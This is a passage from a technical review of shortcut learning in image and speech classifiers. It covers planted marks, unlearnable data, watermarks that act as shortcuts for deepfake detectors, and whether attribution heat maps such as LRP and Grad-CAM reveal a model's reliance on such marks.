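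They started with a pretrained image network, DenseNet-121, and trained it on four datasets in which each class had its own version of each mark. The table gives accuracy on unmarked test images, averaged over three runs. The X-rays belong to three classes, ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

| Dataset | No mark | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
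| Covid X-rays | 93.7% | 35.8% | 34.1% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| ImageNette | 87.2% | 88.1% | 47.5% | 84.2% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 78.5% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4% | 54.5% | 35.4% | 30.1% | 38.4% |

On ImageNette, the dust did no measurable harm, while the sensor pattern more than halved accuracy. Müller and colleagues describe the sensor pattern as nearly imperceptible, based on the small size of the change and on sample images. They don't report a test with viewers, so the ranking of the marks by visibility is less certain than their ranking by damage.

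The dust result also doesn't rule out that the network used the dust, since a test on clean images can miss a shortcut, as it did for Palepu and Beam's X-rays. To find out, Müller and colleagues would have needed to test the network on images of one class with another class's dust added.

The ranking of the marks by harm varies between datasets. All four reduced X-ray classification to roughly chance, while on CIFAR-100 the lens mark was the most harmful. Müller and colleagues suggest that marks are most powerful when the task is hard. But the network scored higher on unmarked X-rays than on any other dataset, so "hard" can't simply mean low accuracy. Pretraining could also explain why the effect varies. If it used ImageNet, as is usual for this network, the network had already learned to recognise the objects in ImageNette before it was trained on marked images, whereas the X-rays were new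 to it. This would fit the result of Lim and colleagues, whose pretrained network relied more on the animal than on its colour.

Müller and colleagues recommend the sensor pattern for protecting data, and they tested it on more realistic collections. On 8,000 photographs of used cars from an online dealer, covering ten models, it cut accuracy from 94.8% to 15.2%. On photographs of celebrities, which the network had to sort into 32 combinations of personal attributes, accuracy fell from 67.9% to 7.5%. On photographs of 20 types of clothing, it fell from 87.7% to 34.1%, so the network still learned a good deal about clothes.

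### Whether heat maps reveal these marks

Müller and colleagues then tested whether four kinds of heat map could expose the marks. A *saliency map* shows how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output. *SmoothGrad* averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. *Integrated Gradients* adds up these effects along a path from a blank baseline to the image. *Grad-CAM* shows which regions matter in a late layer of the network.

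They made a heat map h for each of N images with a network trained on unmarked data, made another with a second network, and calculated

difference = (1/N) √ Σ ( h_first(x_i) − h_second(x_i) )²

In the control condition, the second network also trained on unmarked data. This control matters because two networks with the same training set-up still produce somewhat different heat maps.

| Method | Control | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
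|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 ± 2.3 | 9.1 ± 2.4 | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 8.1 ± 2.3 | 15.9 ± 1.9 |
| Saliency map | 9.7 ± 2.5 | 11.7 ± 2.7 | 10.8 ± 2.7 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 11.2 ± 2.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.8 ± 7.8 | 24.4 ± 7.8 | 24.9 ± 7.8 | 25.0 ± 7.7 | 40.2 ± 9.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |

Müller and colleagues write in their abstract that explainable AI methods have difficulty detecting even simple shortcuts. In their results, they report a SmoothGrad difference of 15.9 for the sensor pattern, against 7.5 for the control, and conclude that such a change should allow identification. Each statement fits some of the marks, because the sensor pattern stands out with three of the four methods, while the hue and lens marks are within the spread of the control with every method. Dust is a borderline case with Grad-CAM.

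Müller and colleagues say in one place that these figures come from the X-rays and in another that they combine all four datasets. If they combine the datasets, the weak result for the lens mark could partly reflect ImageNette, where that mark had little effect. The hue result is harder to explain, because the hue mark lowered accuracy by at least 33 percentage points on every dataset yet left the heat maps about as similar as those of two unmarked networks. A tint covers the whole image, so a heat map has no particular place to highlight. The slight background blur in the study by Adebayo and colleagues is also difficult for auditors.

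Even the sensor result is a favourable case, because the comparison requires a network trained on clean data, which someone who suspects a hidden mark usually doesn't have. An auditor can conclude from a large numerical difference that the two networks behave differently, but not that a sensor pattern is the cause.

### Why a faint pattern can be easy to learn

Data that its owner has altered to spoil training is often called *unlearnable*. Some methods for making it use a particular network to calculate a separate change for each image. Others, like those of Evtimov and Müller, apply simple patterns and need no network. As Müller and colleagues summarise, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that unlearnable data works because the added changes are *linearly separable*, meaning that a weighted sum of their values is enough to tell the classes apart. This gives the network a very simple rule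 to learn, even if the changes are too small to see.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take images with d values each and two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Choose a fixed pattern p in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random, and add it at a small strength ε, with its sign set by the class:

x′ = x + yεp

Now multiply each value of the altered image by the matching entry of p and add up the results:

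p · x′ = p · x + yεd

The second term grows in proportion to d, because every value contributes in the same direction. The first comes from the photograph, and since the signs in p are random, most of it cancels. If the photograph's values vary around their average by σ, the first term has a typical size of only σ√d. The ratio of the mark to the photograph is therefore

εd ÷ (σ√d) = ε√d ÷ σ

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale), the ratio is 2.2. If the sums follow a bell curve, their sign gives the right class about 99% of the time. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the ratio is 15.5. If the pattern covered only 22 values, each would have to change by about 0.12, twelve times as much, to match the ratio for the full CIFAR-10 image. A person looking at one small region at a time sees almost nothing, but a weighted sum adds up thousands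 of tiny changes across the whole image.

The network can find p because p is the same in every image of a class. Averaging the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class reduces random variation of 0.25 to about 0.0035, well below the mark's 0.01. If the pattern changed unpredictably from image to image, it would average out too.

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) describes a watermark without such regularity, designed on cryptographic principles so that nobody without the secret key can distinguish marked images from unmarked ones. ResNet-18 networks trained to tell them apart quickly learned to detect every other watermark in the comparison, but not this one. The other watermarks are also meant to be hard for people to see, but that did not stop the networks from learning them.

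### Surviving data augmentation

Developers often use *data augmentation*, which randomly flips, shifts or recolours training images to add variety. This can stop a network from learning a mark without making the mark any less visible.

Jang and colleagues showed this with patches of random noise at a strength of only 0.01. Each class had its own patch position, and half of the training images carried a patch. They then tested ResNet-18 networks on the noise added to an average image, where chance accuracy was 10%.

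| Random flips in training | Accuracy on the noise | Accuracy on unmarked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 92.6% |
| Horizontal | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Horizontal and vertical | 12.9% | 92.3% |

The noise was equally faint in all three cases. The ten patch positions formed five mirrored pairs, so a horizontal flip moved one class's patch to another class's position. Confusing the two classes in each pair would by itself only halve the accuracy, so the flips probably made the patches harder to learn in other ways too.

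A mark may work best if it covers the whole image and is the same in every picture. The sensor pattern fits this well, and on ImageNette the two marks that covered the whole image did far more damage than the dust or the lens mark. But Müller and colleagues cropped their training images to the centre, which may have removed some of the lens mark at the border.

Evtimov and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. Their third mark brightened or darkened overlapping squares by 10%, in the same arrangement for every image of a class. Like the half-transparent number, it held accuracy below 40%. Although it covered much of the image, strong augmentation removed its effect, and the researchers recommend a more visible version that changes brightness by 30%. The 22 bright values, by contrast, reduced accuracy as much as before when the researchers added random crops, flips, rotations and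 colour changes. One possible reason is that random changes in brightness can hide a 10% change, whereas isolated dots at full brightness remain distinctive when they move.

Spread therefore helps a faint mark but isn't necessary for a strong one. Whether a mark survives augmentation depends on which alterations the developer uses. Apart from the flip experiment, these studies changed several properties of a mark at once, so they can't show how much each property contributes.

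### Hidden marks as proof of misuse

Jang and colleagues wanted an invisible mark that would survive image flips and let dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data. Their approach built on networks' existing tendency to associate backgrounds with labels. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs labelled 56% of artificial pictures of empty sea as "ship" and 65% of pictures of empty sky as "airplane".

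A network was trained to make the mark by hiding a clothing picture inside a photograph. A second network had to recover both pictures from the result, and two classifiers had to recognise the photograph's class and the clothing's class. The training also penalised visible changes to the photograph. The marked CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.98 on SSIM, a measure of image similarity on which identical images score 1. SSIM only approximates what people can see, but a score this high suggests that most people would not notice the change.

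The owner then tests a suspect model by subtracting the original photograph from the marked one, adding the dataset's average image, and running the model on the result. If there are ten types of mark, a model that was not trained on the marked data should classify about 10% of these images correctly. Jang and colleagues set the threshold for suspicion at twice the chance rate, here 20%.

In more than 300 training runs across two settings, some with the marks and some without, every model trained on marked data exceeded the threshold, and no other model did. The test also worked on ImageNet, where a network fine-tuned on marked images identified 44% of the marks, compared with 12% for a clean network. The marked network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 70.1%, compared with 70.4% for the clean one. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 71.8% to 68.3%.

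These networks learned the hidden marks but did not depend on them to recognise ordinary objects. A network that can recognise a mark on an empty background may still classify an image by its object when both are present, and Jang and colleagues did not test images in which the mark and the object indicated different classes. It is therefore easier to detect that a network has learned a mark than to show that it relies on it.

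### Provenance watermarks in synthetic speech

Researchers or data owners added the marks described so far because they wanted networks to learn them. Companies that generate synthetic media add *provenance watermarks* so that others can trace where a recording or picture came from. If the synthetic examples in a training set carry a watermark and the genuine ones don't, a detector of fakes can learn the watermark instead of the signs of synthesis.

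Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, demonstrated this with speech. They used PerTh, a watermark too quiet for people to hear, which the speech generator Chatterbox adds by default. They trained one detector on the original recordings and another on the same recordings with every fake watermarked.

The table gives the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where a detector wrongly flags genuine speech as often as it misses fakes. Lower is better, and 50% is chance.

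| Watermark in the test recordings | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained with watermarked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| On fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| On none | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| On genuine speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| On both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The first row resembles an ordinary same-source test, and the detector that learned the watermark looks almost perfect. The third row reverses the test, and the 74.6% error rate means that this detector usually scored watermarked genuine speech as more likely to be fake than unwatermarked fakes. At its normal threshold, it flagged 58% of the watermarked genuine recordings as fake, while the reference detector flagged 0.3%. Because the reference detector barely reacted to the watermark, the training data must be responsible. Two other network designs showed the same pattern.

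The detector also did worse on two collections of speech from other sources, where no watermark had been added or removed. Its error rates were 23.0% and 27.4%, about nine points higher than those of the reference detector.

Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector. Adding PerTh to 100 genuine English recordings raised the number flagged as fake from 4 to 13. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a large amount of speech with this watermark. Two other watermarks raised the number to 7 and 10, and another lowered it to zero, but with only 100 recordings the smaller differences could easily be chance. The detector still caught almost all fakes after the watermark was removed from them, so it had evidently learned real signs of synthesis as well.

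The remedy was to train on two copies of the data, one without watermarks and one with a watermark on every recording, genuine or fake. This removed the correlation between the watermark and the label. Error rates returned to about the level of the reference detector, and adding a watermark to genuine speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

### The counterpart in images

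For images, the best-documented case of this kind involves file compression. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, which leaves traces that people often can't see. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, in which the real photographs were JPEG files and the generated images were uncompressed. Compressing the generated images made a detector more likely to call them real. Compression might have destroyed the traces of generation, so the researchers also compressed real photographs of faces, which have no such traces to lose. The detectors still recognised these as real more often as compression increased, so the loss of those traces cannot explain this second result.

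In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) deliberately planted the same shortcut. They trained three detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images. They applied random compression to both classes for the first detector, compression to only the real images for the second, and compression to only the generated images for the third.

For each level of compression in the test, they calculated the average change in the "generated" score for real images, R, and for generated images, F. Their measure of bias, which runs from 0 to 2, is the average of |R + F| over all levels. If compression merely hides the evidence, the scores of real images rise and those of generated images fall, so R and F cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both move in the same direction.

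| Compressed images in training | Change for real images | Change for generated images | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | +0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Real only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Generated only | +0.624 | +0.252 | 0.876 |

Ricker and colleagues also examined six published detectors using several common alterations, including compression, resizing and rotation, and found that none was completely free of bias. On one pair of datasets, the accuracy of one detector, AIDE, rose with stronger compression although its scores shifted towards "real", so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Heat maps would not necessarily reveal it either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) points out that when a detector relies on a shortcut, a heat map can represent its decision faithfully and still show the wrong cause.

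Provenance watermarks can also interfere with image detectors that never learned them as a shortcut. *Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (2024) argues that a watermark on a forged face may overlap with the traces detectors look for. This disturbance occurs at test time, like the one Clark and colleagues found with watermarked pet images.

*RobustSora* (2025) measures how much detectors of generated video depend on watermarks. It compares ordinary real clips and watermarked generated clips with two altered sets: generated clips with their watermarks removed and real clips with fake watermarks added. These alterations correspond to the two attacks on speech detectors. A detector that fails only when the watermark is missing may be failing because the removal damaged the clip, so the real clips with added watermarks are an important second check.

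Some developers try to keep watermarks out of the training data. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) removed watermarked real photographs from a large dataset for training detectors, because the marks could have become a shortcut for "real". They used a watermark detector and a scan of the files' metadata to find stock photographs. This kind of filtering works only if the developer can recognise the mark. Adding the mark to both classes, as Müller and Debus did, also works for marks that nobody can see or hear, provided the developer knows which watermark is involved and has the software to apply it.

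## How does reliance on a mark grow, and what happens to the real object?

A more opaque mark is easier for a network to detect in each image that carries it. Increasing the mark's prevalence, the share of images that carry it, changes what the network can infer about an image's label when the mark is absent.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and a share q of the dogs but none of the cats carry a stamp. Every stamped image then shows a dog, while an unstamped image shows a dog with probability (1 − q) ÷ (2 − q).

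| Dogs with the stamp | Chance that a stamped image shows a dog | Chance that an unstamped image shows a dog | Best accuracy from the stamp alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% | 75% |
| 1% | 100% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

If every dog has the stamp, the network can reach zero error without using the animal. If half the dogs have it, the stamp is enough to classify a quarter of the images, and the network needs the animal for the rest. If one dog in a hundred has it, the network needs the animal for 99.5% of the images. The network can still learn that a stamp means "dog", because every stamped training image shows a dog.

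### Three patterns of reliance

These cases should lead to different behaviour, and the clean, marked and reversed tests pick up different parts of it.

| How the network uses the mark | Clean test | Marked test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark replaces the animal | Fails | Near perfect | Fails |
| The mark and the animal both count | Falls somewhat | Rises | Falls further |
| The mark counts only when it is present | Normal | Normal or better | Fails |

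Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the last pattern. In held-out images from the same source, the mark always matches the correct class, and on unmarked images the network classifies by the animal. Errors appear only when the mark and the animal indicate different classes, as in the reversed test and the calculation of the spurious score.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced the change from one pattern to another by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars. Some of the dog images had a coloured square in the corner. They raised the share of dog images with the square from 0% to 100% in 17 steps and trained a new network at each step. They then tested each network on unmarked dogs and on ships with the square.

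The networks soon began to label the marked ships as dogs, but they still recognised unmarked dogs until almost every dog in the training set had the square. In a second experiment, Bacha and George fine-tuned a pretrained network on images of cows and of sheep marked with a red square. The network often labelled unmarked sheep as cows, which suggests that it had learned to treat the missing square as a sign of a cow.

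### A handful of marked images

A classifier can learn to respond to a mark from very few marked images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to as few as one image of a chosen class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then added the pattern to test images and counted those whose predicted probability of belonging to that class rose by at least ten percentage points. This measure is looser than the spurious score used earlier, since the predicted class doesn't have to change.

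With a strong pattern of random noise, the count rose significantly after only one to three marked training images on all three datasets. Small, compact patterns generally had less effect. The strong noise lowered accuracy on marked images of other classes even for networks that had never trained on it, so only the additional fall is due to learning. That additional fall began at around 10 to 100 marked examples, or at most 0.2% of the training data. Accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the problem.

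The same thing can happen with ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues removed every image with a certain setting, such as autumn scenery, from a training set and then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, this made a pretrained network significantly more likely to assign other objects in that setting to that object's class.

Their analysis of linear regression helps to explain why so few examples are enough, and a simplified version shows how prevalence and opacity combine. Suppose the mark adds an amount m along one direction of the input, and ordinary images vary along that direction with standard deviation σ. Let γ be the share of all training images that carry the mark, and r the average error that the other features leave on those images. If they leave no error on average elsewhere, the best-fitting weight for the direction is γmr ÷ (γm² + σ²).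 Adding the mark to a new image then raises the output by

r × γm² ÷ (γm² + σ²)

A mark ten times stronger can be a hundred times rarer and still produce the same fraction of the maximum response. If m is ten times σ, the mark must appear on one image in 100 to produce half the maximum. If m is 100 times σ, one image in 10,000 is enough to produce half, and one in 1,000 produces 91%.

This is compatible with the theorem of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are insensitive to amplification. Amplification multiplies a feature's random variation along with its signal, whereas a bolder stamp doesn't make the photograph underneath more variable.

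### Opacity and exceptions together

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, varied a mark's opacity and its reliability in the same experiment. They blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of every CIFAR-10 image. The digits were random in the reference data, while in the skewed data they matched the class on 15 of every 16 images, or 127 of every 128. Because every image had a digit, this changed how well the mark predicted the class but not how often it appeared. The table shows the error rates of a pretrained ResNet-18 on test images with random digits.

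| Opacity of the digit | Random digits in training | Matched on 15 of 16 | Matched on 127 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.1% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 0.75 | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% |

The faint digit with more exceptions added 3.1 percentage points of error compared with the reference. Making the digit bolder raised this to 7.2 points, and so did removing most of the exceptions. Doing both raised it to 21.0 points, so the two changes reinforced each other.

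### Symbols on chest X-rays

A common mark doesn't always replace the core feature. Palepu and Beam's supervised network classified clean X-rays normally but failed the reversed test, so it relied on the symbols only when they were present.

The design helps explain such complete reliance. About 81% of the training images carried the correct symbols and 10% carried none. The other 9% carried the symbols for all the findings the patient did *not* have.

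In training, a wrong symbol could appear alone only if the patient had all four of the other findings, so a lone symbol was almost always right. The 9% of misleading images therefore did little to train the network not to rely on lone symbols, which the reversed test used.

The normal AUROC on clean X-rays also does not show that the network still detects findings at its usual threshold, because AUROC depends only on how the X-rays rank. A network that had learned to associate a missing symbol with health could score all clean X-rays lower and miss many findings at that threshold without any change in AUROC.

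Palepu and Beam compared this network with one trained by *self-supervision*, or learning from the data without separate labels. They used CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to give matching outputs for an X-ray and its written report. To classify an X-ray, they compared its output with the average output for 50 reports that described only the finding in question.

They then trained both networks further on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays from a second collection. The table gives the average AUROC for the networks that had first trained with symbols.

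| Network | Clean test | Marked test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before further training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP, after further training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |
| Supervised, after further training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |

Further training hardly reduced the supervised network's reliance on the symbols, probably because the new images had no symbols, so relying on them never caused an error that training could correct. But the CLIP network's score on the reversed test rose from 0.165 to 0.648.

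Palepu and Beam attribute the difference to the reports, which describe an X-ray in more detail than yes-or-no labels do. However, they also gave the CLIP network a new final layer trained only on unmarked X-rays, while the supervised network kept the final layer that had learned to use the symbols. Some of the improvement may come from this new layer. The comparison before further training avoids this problem, but in it the CLIP network had a smaller advantage (0.165 against 0.001) and was much worse at reading clean X-rays. The test set also had only 234 images.

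### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* compares convolutional networks with multilayer perceptrons and vision transformers. A multilayer perceptron gives every pixel its own weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and calculates how each one relates to the others. It usually adds a *positional encoding* to each patch, a set of numbers that indicates where the patch was in the image.

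The researchers put a 4 × 4 pixel white square in a different place for each class, or changed the brightness of one region according to the class. They measured reliance as the difference in accuracy between marked and unmarked test images. For the white square, the difference was smallest for convolutional networks, larger for multilayer perceptrons, and largest for transformers with positional encodings. Transformers without positional encodings performed much like convolutional networks.

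The abstract states that transformers *without* positional encodings relied most on the shortcuts, but the results and conclusion state the opposite. The results and conclusion are more plausible because the square looked the same in every class, so only its position carried information, and a transformer without positional encodings has little access to position.

Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, increased reliance on the marks. The researchers suggest that when training is fast, the network settles on easy patterns before it has learned others. Shah and colleagues, however, found no learning rate that stopped their networks from relying entirely on the simple feature, so a lower rate may help with only some marks. The measure also includes no reversed test, so a network that classifies unmarked images well but follows a mark whenever one appears would seem resistant.

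Which design relies more on a mark depends on the mark and on pretraining. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, the digit was always in the same corner, so its shape carried the information. With pretrained networks, the bold digit and the fewest exceptions, error rose by 14 percentage points for a small transformer, 21 for ResNet-18 and 45 for VGG-11, an older convolutional network. When the researchers trained from scratch, the transformer's error rose by 45 points and ResNet-18's by 41 with the bold digit, and by 7 and 28 points respectively with the faint digit.

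### Whether the network loses the core feature

A network that fails the reversed test may never have learned the core feature, or may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by removing the shortcut at test time. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They reported *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background.

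| Background matches the bird in training | Ordinary backgrounds | Plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well once the misleading backgrounds were gone. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, may partly explain this. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit at the top and the core feature below.

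When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A linear classifier trained on the output of their last convolutional layer could still recover information about the lower picture when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less when it was a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier could recover all three kinds of picture well.

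This suggests a repair that needs little retraining. A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one trained on a small, balanced set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that, after this repair, networks from ordinary training perform about as well as networks trained with a specialised method for protecting the worst group.

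### Why a few exceptions matter

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much a learned shortcut slows down the learning of the core feature. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the two agree. A network that has made the best use of the shortcut gives the label it suggests a probability of λ. Its remaining error is 1 − λ on the examples that agree and λ on those that don't, so the average is

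λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

Without the shortcut, the network would start from a probability of 0.5 and an average error of 0.5. With cross-entropy loss, this error drives learning, so the shortcut multiplies the initial learning signal for the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). The factor is 0.36 when λ is 0.90, 0.19 when it is 0.95, 0.04 when it is 0.99, and zero when there are no exceptions.

In experiments on artificial data with unlimited new examples, networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when λ was 0.99. They used largely separate groups of units for the two features, and when λ was high, the shortcut units kept their weights after the network learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works mainly by reducing the weights on these units.

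### Where the damage is in the network

Tsoy and Konstantinov seem to reach a different conclusion. They report that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut, while deep layers mostly lose the core feature. The meaning of this result depends on how they measured it.

They divided each network into six blocks and trained some on skewed data and the others on clean data, in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. To measure *forgetting* by the first few blocks, they trained those blocks on skewed data and the later ones on clean data, and recorded how much of the extra error remained. To measure *encoding*, they swapped the two kinds of data and recorded how much of the extra error disappeared. The table shows how much each further block added, as a share of the total extra error, for ResNet-18 with the bold digit and the fewest exceptions.

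| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Forgetting | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

Most of the encoding happens in the middle of this network, so "shallow" describes its location only loosely. On the celebrity photographs, most of it happened in block 5.

Training only the last layer on clean data removed 76.1% of the extra error. The error rate would fall from 25.3% to roughly 9%, compared with 4.3% for the reference network. Kirichenko and colleagues would predict this result. The last layer can't erase features that earlier layers have extracted, so "forgetting" in that layer means giving the core feature too little weight.

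Both findings can therefore be true of most of the damage. Across the pretrained networks and datasets with the fewest exceptions, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting. A new last layer could not repair the remaining 12% to 33%, which was mostly in the block just before it. To that extent, the network had lost part of the core feature rather than just stopped using it.

The loss can be larger when the core feature is an unreliable guide to the label. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that ordinary training improves the features available to a new last layer only if the core feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, training can leave a network with worse features than it had after pretraining. Planted marks can easily create this situation, because a mark can match the label on every image while some photographs are ambiguous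 or mislabelled.

The repair also depends on the images used for retraining. A balanced set includes images in which the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels, so relying on the shortcut causes errors. The unmarked X-rays in Palepu and Beam's experiment included no such images, and the supervised network kept relying on the symbols. A developer must already know what the mark is to build a balanced set.

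## Do heat maps show whether a model relies on a mark?

Attribution maps might reveal a mark that the developer doesn't know about, because making a map takes only the model and an ordinary image. If the map for a picture of a dog is brightest over a stamp in the corner, the developer knows to investigate the stamp. This works only if the map would look different for a model that ignores the stamp, and the evidence on whether it would is mixed.

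### How attribution methods work

The most direct method is to hide part of the image. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, describes covering one square of a picture with a black box, measuring how much the prediction changes, and repeating this for every square. This is slow because the network has to process a new image each time. The method can also miss a mark larger than the box, since the part still showing may be enough for the same prediction.

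The saliency maps described earlier show the *input gradient*, which takes one calculation for all pixels. The gradient can mislead when the class score has levelled off. If a network already gives a stamped picture a near-maximum score for "dog", making the stamp slightly fainter may not change the score. The gradient at the stamp is then close to zero, even though removing the stamp would change the prediction.

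*Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of images that fade from a *baseline*, usually a black image, to the picture. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline. With a baseline of 0, a pixel with value 0.8 and average gradient 5 has a contribution of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score.

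*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Let R_j be the relevance of unit j, and let z_ij be what unit i contributed to unit j, usually the value of i times the weight of the connection. Unit i then receives

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij ÷ Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

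If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two pixels contribute 2 and 1 to it, the pixels receive relevances of 4 and 2. The LRP-ε variant adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, and LRP-αβ distributes relevance separately across positive and negative contributions.

*Grad-CAM* highlights regions instead of single pixels. It uses the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids that each record where a learned pattern appears. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

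None of these numbers has a simple meaning. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that, like Integrated Gradients, divide the whole output among the features and add the attributions for two models when the models are added together. With such methods, a positive attribution doesn't generally mean that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero doesn't mean that the score is insensitive to the feature. For example, suppose a score depends only on a stamp's opacity, rising by 5 as the opacity goes from 0 to 0.5 and falling by 5 as it goes from 0.5 to 1. With no stamp as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the opacity of a fully opaque stamp an attribution of zero.

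### The photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known success for heat maps. The study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns from several areas of the picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two found horses almost equally well, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right images above the others) of 81.6% and 80.5%.

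The network's LRP map was brightest over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest over the bottom left corner, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits showed that the classifier relied on the tag, as the heat map had suggested. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

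It took a person looking at individual maps to find the tag. To speed this up, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a clustering method called *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, which has four steps:

1. Make an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a coarse grid, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Eigenvalues close to zero indicate groups with few links between them.
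4. Look for a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues, which suggests how many groups there are, and have a person inspect the groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the method separated the horse pictures into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other features of show jumping. The tagged pictures formed the other two, one group of upright pictures and one of wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged pictures.

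The researchers already knew about the tag, so finding it again was a check on the method. The clustering also led to a new discovery about the neural network, which had learned to use the borders added to pictures of aeroplanes. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced plain blue strips around aeroplanes. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output. Nobody had noticed that the network used the strips when inspecting the heat maps by hand.

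The tag forms two groups because the clustering compares where maps are bright. This is a weakness, since the same mark in two places looks like two strategies. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that a watermark whose position varies would probably be split across several clusters.

### Early tests with planted features

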